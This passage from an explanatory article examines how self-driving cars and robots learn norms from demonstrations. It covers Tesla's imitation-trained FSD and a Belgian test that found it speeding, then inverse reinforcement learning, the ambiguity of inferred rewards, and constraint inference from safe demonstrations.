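A cloned network may roll through the same junction without having a feature that Tesla can disable. Tesla would have to find the clips that taught it this, replace or outweigh them, retrain the network, and check that nothing else had become worse. It could also add a reward for stopping, or a hand-written rule on top of the network. The 2022 recall is therefore poor evidence of what imitation does, though people sometimes cite it for that, and better evidence of what regulators lose when there is no written rule to inspect.

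### Elluswamy's case for learning values from data

Elluswamy argued the opposite in October 2025, in a talk at the International Conference on Computer Vision and its written version. The first reason he gave for training one network to turn camera input into driving controls was that human values are very hard to codify and easier to learn from data.

In Elluswamy's main example, a large puddle covers the car's side of a road. The car can drive through the puddle or go around it by entering the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is normally dangerous, but here the driver can see far enough ahead to know that nobody is coming, so most people would go around. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through water of unknown depth and another to each second in the wrong lane, and specify how both vary with visibility, speed and the width of the road. Elluswamy says that a person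 makes this decision at a glance, and that self-driving cars face small dilemmas like it all the time. He argues that a network trained on human driving picks up the values behind people's choices.

In one scene from his second example, chickens are crossing the road, and the car should wait for them. In another, geese are sitting in the road with no intention of leaving, and the car should go around them. A system that passes its planner only a list of objects and their positions may leave out this difference.

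This argument works well for many norms. Nobody has written down how long to wait for a goose, and any list of rules would have gaps, as with the robot carrying a cup through a bedroom. In these cases, most drivers also behave in roughly the way that people approve of, so a car that copies the descriptive norm learns the injunctive norm too.

A speed limit, by contrast, is about the easiest norm to codify, since it is a number on a sign, but it is hard to learn from ordinary driving because so many drivers exceed it. Elluswamy's argument does not cover such norms unless somebody filters the data for compliance. If the argument is right about puddles, a cloned car would probably be considerate in unwritten matters and less dependable about written rules that people often break.

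Tesla's own test results partly fit that expectation. On fixed routes in six European cities, trained safety drivers counted an interaction as failed if they had to intervene. FSD passed 99.9 percent of tests of yielding at a bike lane and all 1,181 tests of yielding to a tram. Its lowest pass rates were for stop signs and for keeping out of bus lanes, both about 93 percent. But it passed 99.5 percent of tests in school zones, which does not fit so well. The results also do not include the reasons for the interventions.

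Tesla has also said that imitation is only part of the training. In the same talk, Elluswamy described a world model, trained on the fleet's recordings, that generates camera images and serves as a simulator. Tesla can use it to test a new policy on old situations, and he said it could also support large-scale reinforcement learning aimed at driving better than people do. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so Tesla would have to score behaviour explicitly, but Elluswamy did not describe the reward function. If it resembled Waymo's in 2022 and covered mainly crashes, the car would still learn how closely to follow speed limits from the demonstrations.

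### Three days in Belgium

Johanna.be, a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested FSD in July 2026 in places where cars are supposed to drive slowly. The group drove one Model 3 for about 400 km over three days. According to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026), which draws on the group's report, the car ran FSD version 14.2.2.6 in Standard mode. The testers set the speed offset, the percentage by which a driver can tell the car to exceed the limit, to zero. They also turned off contextual maximum speed, which raises the car's top speed to suit the surrounding traffic.

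| Type of street | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in Brussels | Over the limit on 16 of 29 segments (55%) |
| Residential "home zones", limit 20 km/h | Over the limit in 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists | Repeated attempts to overtake; correct limit displayed on none of 6 |

On the 16 segments where the car sped, its highest speeds averaged 44 km/h, according to Carscoops. *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), johanna.be's own summary, calls this figure the average speed, and some coverage wrongly implied that the car drove at 44 km/h throughout. The excess is still serious, as the group cites World Health Organization figures by which a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30.

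On roughly 90 percent of the tested 30 km/h segments, the screen showed the supervising driver a limit that was too high, so it was wrong even more often than the car's speed. In many cases it first displayed the 30 km/h sign correctly and then went back to showing 50. Landymore (2026) reports in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* that the supervising driver had to abort several attempts to overtake on the cycle streets. But the group also found that FSD was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way before it had to, which doesn't fit well with that headline.

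The car followed unwritten norms of courtesy but did not reliably obey signs, as one would expect from a network that had copied decent but hurried drivers. The test covered only one car, one software version and a small number of chosen streets, so it cannot show how common the problem is, let alone what causes it.

### Imitation, a wrong map or a setting

Imitation could explain the speeding directly, if many of the drivers in the training clips drove at about 44 km/h on streets like these. It could also have taught the network the wrong cue for slowing down. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that a cloned policy can learn to rely on the wrong cue. In its example, a network that sees the dashboard as well as the road learns to brake when the brake light comes on, because the light and the braking always occur together in the recordings.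 Similarly, a driver in a 30 zone may slow down because of the sign, but the street is often narrow as well. A network that had learned to slow down for narrow streets would drive too fast on a wide street with a 30 sign.

The wrong display suggests another cause. FSD works with an explicit speed limit that it determines from various information, and in Brussels this was usually 50. Brussels made 30 km/h the default in 2021, while 50 is the usual limit in Belgian towns, so an outdated map or a general rule for built-up areas would produce this error. A limit of 50 would not have kept the car below 44. If this is the cause, the network might have learned good habits but been given the wrong limit.

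The car's settings are the least likely of the three explanations, because the testers had turned off the two functions that let the car exceed the speed limit it detected. Standard mode may still have had some effect.

The causes could easily have worked together, with a wrong limit allowing the car to go that fast and habits copied from human drivers leading it to do so. Separating them would require driving the same streets with the correct limit supplied to the car, which Johanna.be could not do from the driver's seat. If the car slowed down, the map or the sign-reading logic would be the main cause. If it kept doing 44 with "30" on the screen, imitation would become much more plausible.

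The attempts to overtake have a similar range of possible explanations. The car may not have recognised the sign for a cycle street, or it may have copied drivers from elsewhere. In the Netherlands, where Tesla's operators recorded about 95,000 miles, cycle streets carry no general ban on overtaking cyclists, so a careful Dutch driver could lawfully demonstrate a manoeuvre that is illegal across the border in Belgium.

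### Tesla's reply and the regulators'

Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions about the Belgian test. Earlier in September, Tesla said in a study that cars with FSD do not speed excessively and that they match the speed of surrounding traffic, according to the Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

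The *Article 39* file supports the same point with data. Tesla took 708 random samples of driving from its European test fleet, all with FSD exceeding the speed limit it had detected and at least one other vehicle travelling in the same direction. Dropping the slowest situations left 680 samples. In 98 percent of these, the car was at or below the median speed of the traffic around it. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle.

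This doesn't answer the question raised by the Belgian test, because Tesla sampled only moments when the car was above the limit its own system had identified. A car doing 44 in a 30 zone would not have qualified if its system had identified the limit as 50. A car on an empty street would also have been excluded, although Johanna.be found the highest speeds when traffic was flowing freely.

Even if the figure did apply, it would show compliance with a descriptive norm, because the car would be matching the median speed of speeding traffic. Tesla regards that as a merit and reasonably argues that a car much slower than everyone around it can be a hazard, especially if it has misread the limit. It asked European regulators for an explicit exemption to let FSD, in certain cases, drive at a speed suited to the traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". Tesla and its critics disagree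 partly about facts and partly about which kind of norm a car should follow.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, had approved FSD in April 2026, and other EU countries then recognised its approval. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs, as well as data from vehicles driven in Europe. RDW said it would consider Johanna.be's report as part of its monitoring, and that conclusions would require a thorough evaluation of the context. Xavier Lesenne, a spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD in Belgium, called FSD a learning system that adapts over time and said the driver "remains 100% responsible". RDW also stresses that the driver must always remain in control.

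That may settle the matter legally, but it relies on the driver knowing the speed limit. A driver who missed the sign and trusted the screen would have had no reason to slow the car down. The system improves when Tesla chooses new data, retrains the network and sends out an update, so driving around Brussels does not by itself teach the car Belgian law.

Swedish investigators were surprised that FSD routinely exceeded posted limits, and regulators in Sweden, Germany and France worried that Tesla's safety data reflected American roads and traffic laws, according to newmobility.news (2026). In September the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, called on the EU to reject both the speed offset and contextual maximum speed (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

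Tesla conceded part of this. In November RDW approved cutting the largest speed offset from 50 percent above the limit to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), the offset now also returns to zero whenever the car starts, and other speed functions are off by default. The product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The changes to the speed settings put a norm into the car without new demonstrations, since a regulator can read and cap an explicit setting. They would not have prevented the speeding in Brussels, where the offset was already zero.

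Germany's transport minister backed EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France, which had at first opposed the system, announced on 4 December that it would vote for it too. The vote is due on 15 December, and approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. A rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

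### Red lights, school zones and school buses

In the United States, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covered about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had driven through red lights and others had entered lanes for oncoming traffic. By December 2025 the agency had counted at least 80 violations.

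Most of these violations seem more likely to come from misperception, or from a small error that led the car into a situation the recordings did not cover, than from copying common habits. Either could make a car break a norm that the drivers it learned from almost always followed. Drivers often speed, but few drive through a light that has been red for a while, and labellers would be unlikely to give five stars to those who do.

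School zones are harder to classify. A petition to NHTSA, supported by videos of several incidents, claims that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) put the number of vehicles at about 1,000. When the agency published the petition in October 2026, it had not decided whether to open a full investigation. A University of Queensland researcher (2026) who spent 100 days with FSD in Australia also had trouble with time-restricted speed limits, such as those near schools.

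These limits are difficult for a system that learns from video, because the same street calls for different speeds at different hours, and the only visible difference may be a flashing light or the small print on a sign. Most recordings of the street will show drivers correctly going at the normal speed, and the network has to learn that a few pixels change which speed is correct. A programmer with an accurate map and a clock could implement the limits much more easily.

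Cars that rely on more than cameras and imitation can also break such rules. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar and use detailed maps, and the company had argued since 2018 that copying drivers was insufficient. In December 2025 it recalled the software on about 3,000 robotaxis because the cars could pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. US states require drivers to stop for such a bus, and most drivers know it. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 violations, some of them after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem.

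## Inferring what a demonstrator is aiming at: the simulated highway experiment

Behaviour cloning copies what drivers did at a stop sign, whatever they were trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour, and the agent then plans its own way to earn that reward. A robot that has watched people carry cups of water around laptops rather than over them might infer that water on electronics is bad, and keep the water away from a tablet in a house it has never visited.

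The engineer Rudolf Kálmán raised a version of the problem in 1964, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave it its present form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used inverse reinforcement learning to teach a simulated car to drive. They called learning a task by watching an expert "apprenticeship learning". Both could drive, but neither was confident they could write down a reward function for driving well. They would have had to assign relative weights to following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Elluswamy later gave much the same reason for training Tesla's network on recordings.

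### Adding up what a driver does

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurements of a state that the designer picks in advance:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … = w · φ(s)

One feature might be 1 when the car is touching another car and 0 otherwise. The designer knows the features φ but not the weights w. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

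μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. This means a car can do as well as its teacher by matching the teacher's feature expectations, even if no one finds out what the teacher wants.

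The algorithm looks for such a policy in four steps.

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, from the recordings. Pick an arbitrary first policy and calculate its feature expectations too.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no bigger than a small number ε, fixed in advance.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

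Suppose the two features are colliding and being in the right lane. The demonstrator never collides and spends 60 percent of the time in the right lane, while the first policy collides 10 percent of the time and spends 20 percent in the right lane. In a simpler version of step 2 that Abbeel and Ng also tested, the first weights are the demonstrator's values minus the policy's, or −0.1 for collisions and +0.4 for the right lane. The next policy will probably keep to the right lane too much and hit the cars in it. The algorithm then makes the collision penalty the dominant weight.

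The guarantee follows from one inequality. If a policy's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then for any weights whose sizes add up to at most 1,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm always stops, and that the number of rounds it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. By then, at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the demonstrator, by the demonstrator's own unknown standard. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or have the car draw one at random before each drive so that the average totals match the demonstrator's.

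The proof also covers the number of demonstrations. With 15 features, its formula requires about 19,000 recorded drives to get within a tenth of the greatest possible reward with 95 percent confidence. The highway experiment used one drive per style, so its success doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Five driving styles

The simulated car travels at 25 metres per second (56 mph) on a three-lane highway. It is faster than all the other cars and cannot slow down. It can steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side, and sometimes leaving the road is the only way to avoid a crash. Fifteen features record which of these five positions the car is in and how far away the nearest car in its lane is.

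One of the researchers demonstrated each style for two minutes. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection.

| Style | Demonstrator's aim | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | 0.0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
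| Right lane nice | Stay right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | Drive off the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | Stay in the middle, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The algorithm reproduced all five driving styles. It does not favour nice driving over nasty driving, so whether the car treated collisions as bad depended entirely on the person demonstrating.

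The last two rows show that inferring a reward can add to copying by distinguishing two motives behind the same collision rate. Both demonstrators were in collision 6 percent of the time, one on purpose and the other out of indifference. For the driver who sought collisions, the learned weight on collisions is the largest that Abbeel and Ng report for that style. For the driver who ignored other cars, it is close to zero, and the weight on the middle lane is 0.813. But the theory guarantees only the behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng warn that this guarantee does not extend to the weights.

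Human judgement also entered through the choice of features. Abbeel and Ng mention "not changing lanes too often" among the things drivers care about, but none of the 15 features records a lane change, so a demonstrator who stayed in lane out of consideration for others could not have taught this directly. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the part of the true reward that the features leave out, so omitting injury to a pedestrian would weaken it far more than omitting a mild preference for the middle lane.

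In a separate test on a 128-by-128 grid, the method approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than simpler methods needed. One simpler method copied the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert and moved at random everywhere else. A reward function gives the agent some information about squares the expert never crossed, provided they share features with squares the expert did cross.

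### Drivers who do not always choose the best route

Matching totals works less well when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Often no single sensible policy has the same totals as an erratic driver, so the algorithm has to mix several policies, and many different mixtures would match. For example, a car could in principle match a driver who spends 1 percent of the time in collision by driving perfectly on 99 trips and staying in collision throughout the hundredth.

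Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the choice with a principle from statistics. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated totals, they take the one that is otherwise most evenly spread, which is the one with maximum entropy. If every action has a certain outcome, this gives

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

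where R(path) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equally good routes are equally likely. A route that is better by one unit of reward is 2.7 times as likely as the other, and one that is better by three units is 20 times as likely.

This noisily rational model of human choice, known as Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people usually choose well and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Training compares how often each feature occurs in the recordings with how often the model predicts it, and adjusts the feature's weight by the difference. If drivers make fewer hard left turns than the model predicted, the reward for hard left turns goes down.

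Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and number of left turns. On 7,403 trips not used to train the model, its most likely route covered 79 percent of the distance driven, compared with 72 percent for the fastest route. The model's route matched at least 90 percent of the driver's route on 53 percent of trips, compared with 43 percent for the fastest route.

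Other versions apply the exponential rule to each turn separately, giving action a in state s a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the best total still available after that action. This can change how likely each route is. Suppose a driver can turn left onto one route or right towards a fork with two, and all three routes are equally good. The path version gives each route a probability of one third, while the turn-by-turn version gives the left route one half and the others a quarter each. A third version, maximum causal entropy, is designed for worlds where actions have uncertain outcomes. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call it the most popular.

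*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers always take their best route and look random only because the observer cannot see everything they care about. The maximum-entropy model is a special case of this model.

Under either reading, the model handles habits badly. A commuter who takes the same slow road every day without thinking will appear to like that road. Drivers who do 44 km/h in a 30 zone will appear to value saving time more than obeying the speed limit, even if most of them think everyone ought to slow down. The inferred reward summarises a descriptive norm, which the demonstrators might not endorse.

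### Google Maps and rewards learned from video

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes what was then the largest published use of the method. Barnes and colleagues trained a reward function on 110 million routes through a road network with 200 million states. They learned a reward instead of a policy partly because an ordinary search algorithm can use a reward for each stretch of road to find the best path to any destination, while a policy needs separate answers for each one.

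The suggested route matched the driver's exactly on 49.6 percent of car trips worldwide, compared with 42.8 percent for a hand-tuned formula that combined travel time with penalties for things such as U-turns. Barnes and colleagues report relative improvements of 15.9 percent for cars and 24.1 percent for mopeds and scooters, which they tested in a smaller set of cities. Much of the gain came from letting the reward for each road segment vary separately.

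One of those segments was a road in Nottingham that the map listed as private property because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and training gave it a large positive reward that cancelled the error. But training would have done the same if the road really had been private and the drivers had been trespassing. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some learned rewards will not reflect what users really want, despite their efforts to remove poor routes. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers were presumably just following its earlier advice.

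The highway simulator and the road map both supplied ready-made features. In 2008 *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* applied the method to a robotic car, but engineers still chose the cost terms that the method balanced. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) still assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A robot that learns from footage starts with only pixels, so researchers have looked for rewards that a network can extract from video.

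*TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a network to estimate how far apart in time two frames of a video are, then rewards a robot for changes that look like progress. The videos need no record of motor commands, and footage of people can help too. The method works poorly on tasks that involve frequent back-and-forth motion. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) predicts how points on an object would move if a person were handling it, and treats that motion as what people prefer at each step. With 10 demonstrations and an hour of practice, a real robot improved at a task on its own.

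Both methods mainly reward completing a task the way people do. If everyone in the videos carries cups slowly past sleepers, some of that care may carry over, but a progress score could also favour a robot that hurries. *FloMo* (2026) notes that learning rewards from passive video also does not produce a model of what will happen next. *FloMo* itself predicts the three-dimensional motion of a scene together with the robot's actions, and it does use language, in the form of a text prompt.

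### Different rewards, same behaviour

Behaviour never determines a single reward function. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy earns the same and any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this case from the start. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they looked for a reward under which the demonstrator beats the alternatives by a clear margin. The noisily rational model also excludes the zero reward, because under that reward it predicts that drivers pick their routes at random.

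Another ambiguity, potential shaping, is harder to remove. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and define a second reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole run, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). That term depends only on where the run starts, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. One reward might give a robot points only when the cup reaches the bedside table, while another adds points for each step closer and subtracts them for each step back. Footage cannot show which of the two the robot's teacher had in mind. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a better algorithm would not help, because both rewards produce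 exactly the same data.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for noisily rational behaviour in a fixed world, the only ambiguity besides shaping concerns places the demonstrator never reaches. Shaping is harmless as long as the world and the discount stay the same, but ambiguity about unvisited places can cause trouble as soon as the robot is moved to a different house.

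Suppose a family films itself carrying cups in a house where every desk has a laptop and there are no laptops elsewhere. In this invented scoring, a delivery earns 1 point and a detour loses 0.1. Reward A subtracts 5 for carrying a cup over a desk, and reward B subtracts 5 for carrying it over a laptop.

| House | Path | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed | Over a desk with a laptop on it | −4.0 | −4.0 |
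| Filmed | Round the desk | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| New | Over an empty desk | −4.0 | 1.0 |
| New | Over a laptop lying on the bed | 1.0 | −4.0 |

The rewards agree on everything that can happen in the filmed house, so more footage from there would not separate them. In the new house, a robot using reward A carries the cup over the laptop. If the designer had included one feature for desks and one for laptops, the simpler version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would have given them equal weight, because the two features always had the same value in the footage. With a penalty of 2.5 for each, both paths in the new house score −1.5, and the robot has no reason to prefer either.

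### The anti-rational driver

The discussion so far has assumed that the demonstrator is at least trying to earn a high reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p, the planner, turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

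For any planner p there is an opposite planner −p, which treats a reward the way p would treat its negative. This means −p(R) = p(−R), and so −p(−R) = p(R). In the highway experiment, the nice driver could be a competent person who wants to avoid collisions. The same two minutes of driving would also fit someone who wants collisions and always picks the worst way of getting them. Filming the driver on other roads would not help tell these two apart, because they would behave the same way everywhere.

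Scientists often prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of p and R. Putting a minus sign in front of both adds almost nothing to the program, so the original and reversed explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the driver wants nothing and just happens to move this way. A realistic account must include a long list of human biases and their strengths, so it is probably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex but don't prove it, and their results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language.

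Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well on well-specified problems, but human judgement still enters through the assumed planner as well as through the demonstrations. For example, choosing the noisily rational model rules out in advance the possibility that the demonstrator is an inept vandal.

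### What more data and better assumptions can settle

The ambiguity between desks and laptops is easier to fix. Footage from a second house would separate the two rewards if somebody there carried a cup past a laptop on a bed. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for recovering a reward this way. Two or more experts who share a reward, but act in different environments or discount the future differently, can reveal it up to a constant if their situations differ enough, which can be checked from their transition probabilities and discount factors. Even when the reward remains ambiguous, data from several experts is sometimes enough to train a good policy for a new environment.

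Using different discount factors in this way requires knowing them, but a person's patience can't be observed directly in a video. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, the true reward may not be among the candidates. It presents algorithms that infer the discount factors and the reward together.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much of a demonstrator's reward can be inferred from behaviour in a single environment. If the demonstrator is noisily rational, unlimited data determine the reward well enough to rank every possible policy correctly in that environment. A perfect demonstrator's behaviour reveals less. For example, recordings of flawless drivers can show which way of driving is best, but not whether clipping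 a kerb is worse than hitting a cyclist, because flawless drivers do neither. Noisily rational drivers occasionally make both mistakes but make the worse one less often, so recordings of them can show which is worse.

The ranking may not hold in a different environment. In the earlier laptop example, reaching across was worth −0.10 under the careful scoring because of the 10 percent chance of a spill. A reward that gives −0.10 for reaching across, whether or not anything spills, produces the same behaviour. If a steadier arm cuts the chance of a spill to 1 percent, reaching across is worth 0.89 under the careful scoring but still −0.10 under the fixed reward. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, rewards that fitted the demonstrations equally well can differ as much as their measure allows. The same is true of a change in the discount.

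These are worst cases, and a particular learned reward may transfer well. The reward learned for Google Maps works for any destination, although that is a mild test because the roads are the same. When Barnes and colleagues applied a reward learned in one region to another, accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to local preferences.

Assumptions about human error have similar limits. According to Skalse and Abate, the noisily rational model still ranks policies correctly when its estimate of how noisy people are is wrong, but it is not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about how the world works. Researchers have built more realistic models that include short-sighted planning and risk aversion. In experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan that Skalse and Abate cite, a wrong model of the human led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

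For some purposes an approximate answer is enough. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that how much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for, and that the ambiguity also affects rewards learned from people's comparisons. For settings where agents respond to one another, as drivers do at a junction, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) replaces the goal of recovering the exact reward with that of finding one that leads to roughly the same responses.

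A learned reward can also reflect things other than preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, warns that this happens when the state description omits something, such as travellers' beliefs or constraints. Drivers who avoid a street because the police have closed it will seem to dislike it, and the learned reward will keep penalising the street after it reopens.

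## Inferring what is forbidden from videos in which nobody does it

Drivers may take a street they dislike if it saves enough time, but no amount of saved time justifies taking one that the police have closed. Constraint inference is a way to identify prohibitions like this from the behavior of demonstrators who obeyed them, usually on the assumption that their reward is known. It can work from safe recordings alone, so nobody has to film water going into a laptop or a knife passing close to a child.

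### Twenty people who walk around a rug

Suppose a room has ten equally good routes across it, six of which go over a rug, and none of 20 recorded walkers steps on the rug. Without a rule, each walker would have a 0.4 probability of missing the rug, and the chance that all 20 would miss it is 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 91 million.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It uses the noisily rational model, in which forbidding some paths removes their terms from Z, the sum over all possible paths, and so makes every remaining path more likely. In the example, each rug-free route has a probability of 1/10 without the rule and 1/4 with it, so the recordings are 2.5²⁰, or 91 million, times as likely if the rug is forbidden. The algorithm picks the prohibition that removes the most probability without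 excluding any path that somebody took.

Avoiding an action is stronger evidence that it is forbidden when the action would have been more rewarding than the alternatives. If each route over the rug were one unit of reward better than the other routes, the chance of all 20 walkers missing the rug would drop to about 1 in 130 trillion.

The same arithmetic also leads to forbidding too much. With only five recordings of people who obey the rule, there is a 77 percent chance that at least one of the four permitted routes goes unused. Banning that route too would make the recordings more likely. Unless something restricts the choice, the best-scoring answer is always to forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one small prohibition at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit too little. The threshold they chose amounts to accepting a prohibition only if it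 excludes at least about a tenth of the paths they would otherwise expect.

In a test of the method, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three free squares as forbidden.

### How a bend in a path reveals a limit

A robot arm has too many possible routes for anyone to list. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Keypoint Constraint Learning (KCL), which works from video with depth information. Vision models outline the objects, choose distinctive points on them and track those points in three dimensions. KCL represents a cup as a few moving points and can reduce a laptop to the centre of its outline. A network then learns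 how the points move in response to motor commands, which makes it a small world model.

KCL assumes that people approximately minimise a cost while obeying limits that the robot doesn't know. The default cost is the total squared movement of the points. To find the limits, it uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best choice available under a constraint. For a cost J and a limit written as g ≤ 0, there must be a number λ, called a multiplier, such that:

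- g ≤ 0, so the choice obeys the limit
- λ ≥ 0, so the limit can push only towards the permitted side
- λ × g = 0, so the limit pushes only when the choice is right up against it
- slope of J + λ × slope of g = 0, so the push exactly cancels any remaining pull towards a lower cost.

Suppose a person moves a cup from one metre left of a laptop to one metre right of it, in two straight steps that meet y metres to the side of the laptop. The squared lengths of the steps add up to J = 2 + 2y². J is smallest at y = 0, where the cup passes straight over the laptop, but the person passes at y = 0.5. The slope of J there is 4y = 2, so the person could have reduced J by moving the cup closer to the laptop.

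Suppose there is an unknown minimum clearance d. Then g = d − y, with slope −1, and the fourth condition gives 2 − λ = 0, so λ = 2. Because λ is not zero, the third condition requires g = 0, so d = 0.5. The cup stayed half a metre away because that was the limit. If the person had carried the cup straight over the laptop, λ would have been zero and the video would have contained no evidence of a required clearance.

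Real demonstrations never satisfy these conditions exactly, so KCL looks for the limits that leave the smallest total imbalance. It starts with many possible limits on distance and tilt, then discards those that no demonstration touches and those it can loosen without making the fit much worse. This took between two and six seconds in the reported tasks.

### What KCL learned

Qiu and colleagues compared KCL with three other methods in simulation. K-VIL imitates the movement of keypoints. ReKep uses a vision-language model to propose constraints. MBIRL infers a reward from the demonstrations but does not infer hard limits. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the percentage of plans that kept the clearance inferred from the demonstrations, and the second is the percentage that avoided the obstacle itself.

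| Method | Driving past an obstacle | Arm carrying a cup | Two arms moving a rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCL | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 92 |
| K-VIL | 18.4 / 99.7 | 63.5 / 97.1 | not tested |
| ReKep | 0 / 60.8 | 64.9 / 97.7 | 19 / 24 |
| MBIRL | 0 / 7.0 | 0.3 / 2.1 | 38 / 82 |

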